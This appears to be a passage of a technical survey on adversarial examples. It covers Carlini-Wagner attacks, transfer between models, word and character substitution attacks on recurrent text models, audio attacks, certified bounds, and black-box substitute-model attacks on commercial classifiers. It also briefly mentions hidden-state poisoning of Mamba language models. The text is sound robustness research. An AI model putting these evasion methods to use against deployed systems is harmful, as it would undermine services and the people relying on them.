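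The other two norms need different procedures. The L-infinity norm penalises only the largest change, which makes gradient descent alternate between pixels, so Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold and gradually lower the threshold. For the L0 norm, they run the L2 attack, freeze the pixel that contributed least, and repeat until the attack fails. This gradually shrinks the set of pixels that can change, whereas JSMA builds up a set of changed pixels.

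### Comparison with earlier attacks and distillation

The table gives the average size of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. The success rate is 100% unless stated.

| Norm and goal | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, easiest wrong class | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2, easiest wrong class | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L-infinity, random target | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
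| L-infinity, random target | Iterated gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity, random target | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The L2 improvement is large, but Carlini and Wagner ran their attack against many wrong classes and kept the best result, while DeepFool ran once. The L-infinity attack is only slightly better than iterated gradient steps. It was a little worse for the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10 (0.0092 against 0.0078), although Carlini and Wagner claim that their attacks are never worse. The new attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower for these two norms.

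Their main test was against defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size at the same temperature. The defender then runs the second network without the division, so its logits are about T times larger than normal. At T = 100, softmax gives the chosen class a probability so close to 1 that the gradients round to exactly zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. Attacks that use those gradients stop working, which is another case of gradient masking.

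The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the logits directly, and it succeeded on every distilled network. The average L2 perturbation for a random target was 2.2 on MNIST, up from 1.76 without distillation, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.33. The CIFAR-10 increase is about 80%, so Carlini and Wagner understate the effect when they conclude that distillation adds almost no value, but the perturbations were still small. L-BFGS also worked again once they gave it their objective, so the earlier failures came from the choice of loss.

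### One-step and iterated samples on a second network

A stronger attack on the source network can be weaker against a different target. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* compared two Inception v3 networks with different random starting weights, another Inception v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. For each source, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio altered 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16 and showed them to the other three. These are the ranges over all pairs of different networks:

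| Attack | Error on source | Transfer rate of samples that fooled the source | Error on target, all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative method | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The ranking of the attacks reverses between the source and target networks. The least-likely-class attack fooled the source almost every time, but its samples raised the target's error only slightly above these networks' error of roughly 22% on clean images.

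The gap between FGSM and the basic iterative method is less clear. It averages about 15 percentage points by transfer rate, but is under 5 by error on all samples. Transfer rate favours FGSM because it counts only the images that fool the source. FGSM produces fewer of these, and they are probably the easier images, which are also more likely to fool the target. An attacker who sends every sample would gain little by choosing FGSM.

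Kurakin and his co-authors suggest that iterative methods overfit to the source network's parameters, but they did not test this. The two-pixel example shows how that could happen. The iterated attack lowered v because of the term −0.0125uv, which is specific to that network. If a second network has the loss 0.5 + 0.04u + 0.02v, with no such term, the FGSM change (4, 4) raises its loss to 0.74 and flips its label, while the iterated change (4, −3) raises the loss only to 0.60 and leaves the label unchanged.

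Perturbation size may also contribute. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, whereas pixels that reverse direction during an iterated attack can end up changed by much less, so FGSM can make a larger average change at the same ε. The least-likely-class attack is targeted and the other two are not, so its low transfer rate can't be due to iteration alone.

A similar pattern appeared when Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. Wiyatno and colleagues report that FGSM samples survived printing and photographing best and least-likely-class samples worst. Later attacks add momentum to the steps or use several source networks to make iterated samples transfer better.

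Raising κ, the confidence setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack, also improves transfer. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and made adversarial samples on one of them. As κ rose from 0 to 20, the transfer rate increased roughly linearly to nearly 100%. When the target class leads by 20 in the logits, it is about 485 million times as probable as any other class, so the sample is far beyond the first network's decision boundary and probably beyond the second's too. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% only at κ = 40.

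High confidence on the source model isn't enough to make an attack transfer, however, since iterated attacks on ImageNet also push the source model towards a confident error. Raising κ lets the perturbation grow, while the ImageNet comparison kept the perturbation budget fixed. The κ result is also limited to MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner give no perturbation sizes for the high-confidence samples, so it doesn't show how much distortion the extra transfer required.

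### Use in current robustness tests

PGD remains a standard test. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, Durgule (2026) runs PGD with 20 steps, a random start and three restarts per image. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) tests its models with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020, which *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the most reliable evaluation to date. Two of the four are versions of PGD (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a logit margin like Carlini and Wagner's, divided by another gap between logits so that multiplying all the logits by a constant, as distillation roughly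 does, doesn't change the ratio. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) finds that most attacks now use cross-entropy, the logit margin or this ratio.

PGD alone still overestimates robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet classifiers using attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

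An attack's results also depend on the software used to run it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise tests of 102 attack implementations on nine networks. They score each implementation by how close its perturbations come in size to the smallest that any of the attacks found. AutoAttack's version of PGD was among the best, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

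## Applying the gradient methods to recurrent networks by unfolding

The 2015 procedure for computing the Jacobian worked only on acyclic networks. In their 2016 paper on recurrent networks, Papernot and colleagues removed the cycles by unfolding the network, a technique they trace to work from the late 1980s. Their larger problem was that the network took words as input rather than pixels.

### Removing the cycle

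Written as a formula, a recurrent layer's update is:

h_t = φ(h_{t−1}, x_t, w)

The layer seems to need its own derivative, which is what defeated the 2015 procedure. But the state at step 3 depends on the state at step 2, never on itself. Substituting the formula into itself makes this explicit and leaves no cycle:

h_3 = φ(φ(φ(h_0, x_1, w), x_2, w), x_3, w)

The ordinary chain rule applies to this unfolded network, whose layers share their weights but each receive their own input. Anyone who trains a recurrent network by gradient descent already unfolds it this way. Training adds up the weight gradients from all the layers, whereas the attacker keeps a separate derivative for each step's input.

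For example, a network could have a single number as its state, h_t = tanh(0.5h_{t−1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0. Its inputs are (1, 0, 0), and its output y is the last state, h_3. The slope of tanh is 1 − h² where its value is h.

| Step | State | Slope of tanh | Derivative of y with respect to this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.968 × 0.5 × 0.868 × 0.5 × 0.420 = 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.868 | 0.968 × 0.5 × 0.868 = 0.42 |
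| 3 | 0.180 | 0.968 | 0.97 |

The last input affects the output directly. Each step further back multiplies an input's influence by another weight of 0.5 and another slope of at most 1, so the largest possible influence halves with every step. An input 20 steps before the end would have a derivative below one in a million. Part of the drop at step 1 occurs because an input of 1 pushes tanh into its flatter range. If all three inputs were 0, the derivatives would be 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

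FGSM uses only the signs of these derivatives, which are all positive. With ε = 0.1, it raises every input by 0.1, and the output rises from 0.18 to 0.32. The linear estimate of this rise is 0.1 × (0.09 + 0.42 + 0.97) ≈ 0.15, close to the actual 0.14. FGSM therefore works unchanged on recurrent networks with continuous inputs, and so do iterated gradient steps, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which use the same kind of derivative.

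### Replacing words

A network that processes text first converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. An FGSM step from one word's embedding almost never lands on another's. Papernot and colleagues used a dictionary of 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers, and only those 10,000 embeddings were legitimate inputs.

Their algorithm picks a word in the review and computes the sign of the derivative of the current class's output with respect to each component of the word's embedding. It then replaces the word with the dictionary word whose embedding differs from the current one in the directions that best match the signs needed to lower that output. It repeats this with other words until the label changes. The attack doesn't need a saliency map because there are only two classes, so lowering one class's output raises the other's.

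Suppose that embeddings have three components, the current word is at (0.2, −0.1, 0.5), and the derivatives are (0.8, −0.3, 0.1). To lower the output, the first and third components should fall and the second should rise.

| Candidate | Embedding | Change | Signs that match | Estimated change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.4) | 3 of 3 | −0.59 |
| B | (−0.9, 0.3, 0.6) | (−1.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 2 of 3 | −0.99 |
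| C | (0.4, −0.5, 0.9) | (0.2, −0.4, 0.4) | 0 of 3 | +0.32 |

The algorithm chooses A, but B would be a better choice by the estimate in the last column, which is the sum of each component's change times its derivative. The results differ because the sign match ignores the sizes of both the changes and the derivatives.

If signs agreed at random, the best of 10,000 words would match in only about 85 of the 128 components, so a perfect match is very unlikely. The replacement can also be far from the original word, where the derivatives may no longer be accurate. As printed, the algorithm uses the Jacobian of the original review throughout, whereas JSMA recomputes it after every change.

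### The film-review experiment

Papernot and colleagues trained an LSTM on just over 2,000 film reviews. A pooling layer averaged the LSTM's outputs over all the words, and a softmax layer turned the result into probabilities for "positive" and "negative". The network classified every training review correctly, but only 78.21% of the 500 test reviews. The attack changed the label of all 2,000 training reviews by replacing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06, or about 13%.

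Averaging the states helps early words keep their influence. If the output of the scalar network were the mean of its three states, the derivatives would be 0.23, 0.43 and 0.32 rather than 0.09, 0.42 and 0.97. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, the network classified the negative review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" as positive after "Excellent" replaced the first word, "I".

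The 100% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm keeps replacing words, without limit, until the label changes. The average of 9.18 words is more informative, but Papernot and colleagues do not report how much it varies between reviews, or how many random replacements would have the same effect. They also do not specify the order in which the attacker picks words, which could make a large difference to the average.

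They give no results for attacks on test reviews. Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon ran a similar attack on held-out reviews in *Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*, a Stanford project report. Their LSTM based its prediction on the final step, so they replaced words starting from the end of each review, changing at most 35 words in reviews of up to 250. Accuracy fell from 82.24% to 39.86%. The second figure comes from a subset of only 291 reviews, but it suggests that the attack doesn't depend on the network having trained on the reviews. It also shows that the attack often fails when the number of replaced words is limited.

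Some of this damage does not require gradients. Anderson and colleagues used a simple word-count model to find the five words that most favoured the correct label, then replaced them with words that favoured the other label. The LSTM's accuracy fell to 59.36%.

It is also unclear how often the new label is wrong. Most readers would probably still take the "Excellent" review as negative, though it is no longer grammatical. But Papernot and colleagues note that their algorithm inserts words with very positive connotations. With nine of them in a negative review, a reader might also find it mixed or positive. They didn't test this with human readers, and they left the grammar of adversarial sequences to future work. Anderson and colleagues found replacements with no obvious sentiment, such as "sonogram", which makes it easier to argue that the LSTM was wrong. But their altered reviews were often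 unintelligible. For example, "This excellent movie made me cry!" became "This excellent tsunga telsim grrr cry".

### Models that output sequences

Some recurrent networks output a sequence, such as a forecast, so there is no label to change. Papernot and colleagues therefore generalise the attacker's problem:

minimise ‖z‖ subject to ‖f(x + z) − y*‖ < Δ

Here y* is the output sequence the attacker wants, and Δ is how far the actual output is allowed to be from it. The size of the perturbation z could be the number of input steps that change.

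The Jacobian now has an entry for every pair of an input step and an output step. If the scalar network outputs all three of its states, the Jacobian is:

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| h_2 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0 |
| h_3 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

The zeros appear because an input can't affect earlier outputs. To change one output step, Papernot and colleagues look for inputs with a large derivative for that step and small derivatives for the others. An attacker who wants to change only h_3 would therefore change x_3. Changing h_2 through x_2 also moves h_3 by about half as much, so the attacker would have to adjust x_3 to keep h_3 fixed.

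The method multiplies the sign of the derivative by the sign of the desired output to decide which way to move the input. This works if the desired and current outputs have opposite signs, but otherwise it can fail. For example, if h_3 is 0.18 and the attacker wants 0.10, both are positive, so the rule raises x_3 and moves the output further from the target. Using the sign of the *difference* between the desired and current outputs would fix this.

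They tested the approach on 100 pairs of synthetic sequences, each 10 steps long, with five input values and three output values per step. They built the data so that each output step was strongly correlated with the input one or two steps earlier. In their example, the attacker altered one output value at step 5 and another at step 8 by making large changes to one input value at step 4 and another at step 6. They give no success rate or average perturbation size, and describe the results as qualitative.

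This example may not count as an adversarial sample. The data link each output to recent inputs, so a large change to those inputs should change the output. Showing that the network made an error would require the correct output for the altered input, which the experiment doesn't provide. The example does show that the Jacobian can identify which inputs an output depends on.

### Ranking every possible substitution

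Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, addressed the question of which position to change. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that character's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated increase in the loss J is:

∂J/∂x^(b) − ∂J/∂x^(a)

One backward pass gives this estimate for every replacement at every position, and the attacker can choose the replacement with the largest estimate. For word embeddings, the estimate is calculated as in the last column of the three-component example, with the loss in place of the output. HotFlip would therefore select candidate B. To make several changes, it uses a beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions at each stage.

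Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier that combined a convolutional layer over characters with a two-layer LSTM. They allowed a change only if the new word was not in the vocabulary, so that most changes would look like typing errors. The attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. It succeeded on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong answer. The median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. This is much better evidence than the 2016 experiment provides that the original labels were still correct and the classifier was wrong.

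Replacing whole words while preserving the meaning was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and did not change very common words such as "the". With one or two replacements, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. The low rate suggests that much of the 2016 attack's success came from its freedom to choose any word in the dictionary. It is not evidence that recurrent networks are robust, because the classifier was convolutional.

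They also compared ways of training the character-level classifier to resist HotFlip. After ordinary training, the attack succeeded 98.16% of the time. Training on embeddings with small adversarial perturbations, which do not correspond to actual text, reduced this to 87.43%, and training on text altered by HotFlip reduced it to 69.32%. Robustness to small changes in the embeddings therefore gave only limited protection against changes to the text.

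### Summaries, translations and speech

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked LSTM networks that summarise or translate text. They first tried a method that optimised the word embeddings freely, then replaced each optimised vector with the nearest real word. This failed on all 100 texts when they used it to force a chosen keyword into the summary. The optimised vectors could be far from any real word, so replacing them with the nearest one undid the attack.

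Their solution was to move back to real words after every gradient step instead of only at the end. They also added two penalties to the loss. One is the sum of the lengths of the changes to each word's embedding, which favours leaving most words unchanged, whereas an ordinary L2 penalty would change nearly every word slightly. The other penalises distance from the nearest real word, which keeps the search out of regions with few words.

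The texts to summarise had 30 to 36 words on average, and the sentences to translate had 11.5:

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translations: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different word at every output position | 84–86% | 2.2–2.9 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One chosen keyword in the output | 99.6–99.8% | 2.0–2.3 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two chosen keywords | 88–97% | 5.0–5.6 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
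| Three chosen keywords | 37–43% | 8.9–9.4 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

Some attacks succeed without the network making a mistake. In one example, the attacker wanted the German translation to contain "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"), and the attack inserted "dog" into the English sentence, so "Hund" was a correct translation. Cheng and colleagues checked whether their changes preserved meaning by running a sentiment classifier on 500 altered texts. The sentiment changed in only 2.2% of them, but two sentences with the same sentiment can have completely different meanings.

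They conclude that these networks are more robust than convolutional image classifiers, for two reasons unrelated to recurrence. The input words come from a finite set, so changes are easier to notice, and the number of possible outputs is enormous, so some may be impossible to produce.

Attacking a recurrent network that processes speech avoids the problem of discrete inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, which converts a recording into 50 frames per second and uses an LSTM to predict a character for each frame. They computed gradients through the LSTM and the audio preprocessing, back to the raw recording. Their objective has the same form as that of the L-BFGS attack, with a target phrase in place of a target class.

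They took 100 recordings and chose 10 random target phrases for each. Every attack produced exactly the target transcription. The average perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. Each adversarial sample took about an hour to generate on one GPU, and the samples stopped working when played through a speaker and recorded again. Unfolding evidently works on long sequences of frames, at least when the attacker can run thousands of optimisation steps.

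Carlini and Wagner also tested FGSM, which could cause an untargeted transcription error but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss for the target phrase fell at first along the FGSM direction, then levelled off well before the transcription matched it. They took this as preliminary evidence against the linearity explanation for audio, and suggested that the preprocessing and the many LSTM steps make the output highly non-linear.

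This bears on Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that LSTMs should be vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. LSTMs are clearly vulnerable, but linearity doesn't seem to be the reason here. However, the test doesn't isolate the LSTM, because the preprocessing is also non-linear. The failure isn't specific to recurrent networks either. Targeted FGSM had succeeded only 2% of the time on an ImageNet network, so producing a chosen answer in one step may simply be too hard.

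### Certified bounds for recurrent networks

Attacks give only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that works. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) calculates a lower bound, a size below which no attack on a recurrent classifier can succeed. The paper describes its method as the first to guarantee this for recurrent networks.

The method encloses each non-linear function between two straight lines. For example, if the input v to a tanh unit lies between 0 and 1, then tanh(v) is at least 0.76v and at most 0.79v + 0.07. Substituting these lines into the unfolded network, from the output back to the inputs, gives a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound for each class's score. The input is safe if the correct class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score. A binary search finds the largest perturbation budget for which this holds.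 LSTMs multiply the outputs of different gates, so Ko and colleagues enclose these products between planes instead of lines.

They trained networks to classify MNIST digits that arrived in 4, 7 or 14 pieces, and compared their bounds with an adapted Carlini-Wagner attack. These are the average L-infinity sizes for networks with 32 hidden units:

| Network | Steps | Certified safe size | Size found by the attack | Ratio |
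|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 4 | 0.019 | 0.256 | 13 |
| Simple recurrent | 7 | 0.013 | 0.242 | 19 |
| Simple recurrent | 14 | 0.008 | 0.289 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.017 | 0.264 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.010 | 0.315 | 32 |

The smallest perturbation that works lies in a wide range between the certified size and the size the attack found. The gap grows with the number of steps, probably because each step adds another approximation. So the falling certified sizes don't show that longer sequences make a network easier to fool. The attack in fact needed its largest perturbations at 14 steps. Its figures may also be too high, because Ko and colleagues adapted the attack to favor success over finding the smallest change.

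They also calculated bounds for changes to a single step. On digits represented as a series of pen movements, the network tended to tolerate larger changes to later movements than to earlier ones, the opposite of the pattern in the scalar example. Their explanation is that changing an early movement shifts everything drawn after it. A trained network can evidently depend heavily on early inputs, so an input's influence need not fade over later steps. But the bounding method may exaggerate the pattern, because a change to an early input passes through more approximations.

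For a question classifier, the words with the smallest bounds included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a location. The bounds apply to distances between embeddings, so they guarantee the same label only for replacement words whose embeddings are close enough to the original word's.

Certifying 1,000 samples on a server with 16 GPUs took about 4 hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for those with 14. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), a later method, Cert-RNN, gives tighter bounds and is at least 19 times faster.

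### Forecasting and state-space models

The early attacks suit forecasting models better than text classifiers because forecasting models already take numbers as input. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes how researchers first attacked forecasting models by replacing the classification loss with the squared error of the forecast, which made FGSM and the basic iterative method work on LSTMs and on GRUs, a simpler type of gated recurrent network. *Fre-CW* (2025) covers targeted attacks that push a forecast as close as possible to a chosen sequence, the problem Papernot and colleagues had posed for sequence outputs. *ARB4WM* (2026) applies FGSM and PGD to world models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Its attacks can target the agent's choice of action or the model's internal predictions.

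State-space models also carry a state from one step to the next, but their basic update is linear. In one dimension it is h_t = ah_{t−1} + bx_t, so the derivative of h_t with respect to an earlier input x_i is a^(t−i)b. If a is between 0 and 1, the influence of an input fades, as in the scalar example, but no tanh shrinks it further. Full models add non-linear layers around this update, and an attacker can differentiate through those too.

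*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) runs PGD on a state-space forecaster called Spacetime, and notes that the attack is possible because every part of the model is smooth. The attack must stay below the threshold of a tampering detector, rather than within a limit on the perturbation's norm. Training on the attacked data reduced the forecast error under attack by up to 10%. However, attacks that used no gradients and had no access to the model caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. The difference may be due more to the step size than to the use of gradients, but it means that resistance to this PGD attack is weak evidence of robustness.

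In Mamba, a state-space model for language, the input also controls how much of the previous state the model keeps. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found that some short inputs can overwrite much of the state. They did not find this weakness in pure Transformers, which can access earlier words directly.

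## Transfer from neural networks to decision trees and other classifiers

The attacks described so far all differentiate the model they run on. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular pixel is brighter than 0.2, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and FGSM would leave the image unchanged. The 2016 study *Transferability in Machine Learning* tested whether adversarial samples made on other models still fool trees.

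### Five kinds of classifier and how to attack them

Papernot and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST:

- a neural network with four convolutional layers
- logistic regression with ten classes
- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates each digit from the rest with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin
- a decision tree
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training image

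A sixth classifier, the ensemble, took a vote among these five.

FGSM works directly on the first two, but the other three needed their own methods. The SVM has a weight vector w_k for each digit k, and the attack moves the image a distance ε straight against the vector for its current digit:

x_adv = x − εw_k/‖w_k‖

In the two-input example from the first section, with weights (3, −2) and ε = 0.1, this changes the input by (−0.083, 0.055) and lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.06, which flips the label. An SVM's score for digit k is differentiable, with gradient w_k, although Papernot and colleagues classify SVMs as non-differentiable. Only the final choice of a label has no useful derivative, and the same is true of a neural network.

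For the nearest-neighbour classifier, they attacked a smoothed version in which every training image z votes for its own label with weight e^(−‖z−x‖²). Suppose a training point of class A lies at 0 on a line, one of class B lies at 1, and the input x is at 0.4. The real classifier outputs A, and small movements of x don't change its output. The smoothed classifier gives A 55% of the vote, and its derivative shows that moving right lowers that share. At 0.6 both versions output B. Strictly, this is already a transfer attack, since the attacker makes the sample on one model and uses it on another.

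To attack a decision tree, the attacker starts at the leaf (the end point of a path through the tree) where the input lands, finds a nearby leaf with a different label, and changes whichever components would send the input there instead. If the last question was whether pixel 410 is brighter than 0.2 and the two answers lead to "3" and "8", changing that one pixel is enough. The attacker has to know the tree's structure but doesn't need derivatives. The algorithm doesn't try to find the smallest change, but in practice it altered very few pixels.

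### Transfer within one technique

To measure transfer between models of the same kind, Papernot and colleagues split 50,000 training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each set. They then altered the 10,000 test images to fool each model, adjusting the attack where they could so that it almost always fooled that model.

Logistic regression was the most vulnerable, with transfer rates above 94% between every pair of logistic regression models. Between neural networks the rates were at least 49%. SVMs, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted each other's samples better, and Papernot and colleagues conclude that differentiable models are more vulnerable to this kind of transfer. They suggest the wide margins of SVMs might help, and that trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers might be robust because they are not differentiable.

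Perturbation size could explain much of this. FGSM with ε = 0.3 can change every pixel by 0.3. The SVM attack used ε = 1.5, but there ε is the length of the whole perturbation, so the root-mean-square change per pixel was only 0.054. The tree attack's changes were also tiny. Only the nearest-neighbour result is hard to explain by size, because those samples also came from FGSM. However, a nearest-neighbour classifier consists only of its training images, so two trained on separate sets share no components.

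### Transfer across techniques

For the main experiment, they trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images and tried to make the perturbations equally large. FGSM used ε = 0.25 and the SVM attack used ε = 5, over three times its earlier value. The average change was 11.5% in the L1 norm for every source except the tree. The tree's changes averaged only 1.05%, about the same as turning 8 of the 784 pixels from black to white, so it is hard to rank the tree against the other sources.

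| Source | Target | Share of samples misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SVM | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Ensemble | 44.14% |
| Range over all sources | Decision tree | 47.20–89.29% |
| Range over all sources | Neural network | 0.82–38.27% |

The decision tree was the most vulnerable target and the neural network the most resistant, with the nearest-neighbour classifier also fairly resistant. Adversarial examples crafted on logistic regression were more effective than those crafted on the neural network against every target except the neural network itself.

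Papernot and colleagues set out to show that transfer is consistently strong both within and across techniques, but they describe what they found across techniques as a "strong but heterogeneous phenomenon". This description fits the rates, which range from under 1% to over 91%, much better than consistently strong transfer does. They conclude that an attacker needs to know very little about a model, and doesn't even need to know what kind it is.

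The 91.43% figure is less surprising given how similar logistic regression and a linear SVM are. Both score each digit with a weighted sum of the pixels, and both learned their weights from the same images. They differ mainly in the loss they minimise, so this result is closer to transfer within a technique than between techniques.

The figure for the tree does measure transfer between techniques, but it may not mean that the tree shares a weakness with logistic regression. The background of an MNIST digit is almost uniformly black, so a tree can usefully split on whether a pixel is brighter than, say, 0.1. FGSM with ε = 0.25 pushes many background pixels past such a threshold, and random changes of the same size would too. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that noise hardly affects neural networks, but Papernot and colleagues report no such test for the tree. It is therefore unclear how much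 of the 87.42% depends on the direction of the perturbation.

The neural network's apparent resistance may partly reflect a weak attack. If the range of 0.82% to 38.27% covers the network's whole column in the matrix, it includes the samples made on the network itself. In that case, FGSM at this perturbation size fooled the network at most 38.27% of the time, even with full access to it, and its samples would be expected to fool other classifiers less often too. A stronger attack on the network might have changed the ranking of the source models.

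The ensemble did better than three of its five members because wrong votes can be split between different digits. If logistic regression, the SVM and the tree are all wrong but the other two models are right, the correct digit wins with two votes unless at least two of the wrong models choose the same digit. The ensemble's 44% error rate suggests that they often did.

### Substitute models

In these experiments the attacker needs some way of crafting samples on the source, which for FGSM and its relatives means usable gradients. The target only has to classify the finished sample, so it can be a tree, a vote or a web service. An attacker who can't differentiate the target can therefore train a substitute that is differentiable. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, worked out how to do this without the target's training data and with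 access only to its labels:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
4. Add a new input for each existing one by taking a small step from it, and return to step 2.

After a few rounds, the attacker runs FGSM or JSMA on the substitute. The fourth step determines which labels the attacker asks for. If F is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave to x, the new input is:

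x + λ sign(∂F/∂x)

with λ usually 0.1. The aim is to ask about places where the substitute's output changes quickly. Choosing inputs with Gaussian noise instead didn't work, and substitutes trained that way failed to learn.

The set doubles every round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. A later refinement makes new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each round after the third, which reduces the labels needed for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. Another reverses the sign of the step size λ every few rounds, which raised the agreement between a substitute network and a target network from 78% to 89% of test images. The suggested reason is that the steps would otherwise leave the valid range of pixel values. Negative steps may also help because they lead towards the decision boundary, while positive steps raise the substitute's score for the current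 label and so lead away from it.

A substitute doesn't have to be an accurate classifier. On traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes was only 60% accurate, but its adversarial samples transferred about as well as the others' or better. The substitute's design mattered more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its impact limited. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, transfer rates for nine designs ranged from 43% to 76%. The target's own design had the highest rate, and removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop.

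They ran JSMA until it had changed a fixed number of pixels, instead of stopping as soon as the label changed. An average of 14.7% of the samples fooled the target when 7.14% of the pixels were changed, and 55.5% did when 28.57% were changed. For the same total change, JSMA and FGSM transferred about equally well. But 28.57% of an MNIST image is 224 pixels, and the 2015 study had found digits readable with up to half that many altered.

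*Practical Black-Box Attacks* also presents the method as working on non-differentiable targets such as decision trees, but the support for this is indirect. Substitute networks agreed with a decision tree on only 49% to 63% of test images, compared with 77% to 89% for the other four kinds of target, and logistic regression substitutes agreed with it on 34% to 42%. Papernot and colleagues do not report how often the tree misclassified adversarial samples made on these substitutes. A tree's boundary consists of many small steps, which a smooth model evidently has trouble copying, even when it trains on more than 50,000 labels. The tree in the cross-technique experiment was easy to fool, but the source model there had trained on 50,000 real digits, whereas these substitutes trained on synthetic variations of only 100.

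### Hosted classifiers in 2016

Papernot and colleagues then uploaded MNIST to three commercial services that automatically trained a model on a customer's data, and attacked the resulting classifiers. MetaMind, which offered deep learning, returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. A substitute model whose training started from 150 MNIST test images produced FGSM samples that fooled MetaMind's classifier 84.24% of the time at ε = 0.3. The attack also worked without images from the original dataset. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was only 67% accurate, but its samples still fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.72% of the time.

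The classifiers from Amazon and Google were both about 92% accurate on clean digits. These are the shares of samples they misclassified, again at ε = 0.3:

| Labels requested | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
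| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

After the attack, Papernot and colleagues found in Amazon's documentation that its service used logistic regression, but they never learned what Google used. The 96.19% for Amazon therefore measures transfer between two logistic regression models, the easiest case in their own experiments.

The researchers attacked real services without knowing what was inside them, but they had ordered the models themselves, for a task they had chosen. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google meant its Prediction API for customers' own data, whereas its Cloud Vision service came already trained on large amounts of Google's data. Success against the first is weak evidence that an attack would work against the second. The images that Liu and colleagues used against Clarifai.com are better evidence about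 a ready-made commercial classifier.

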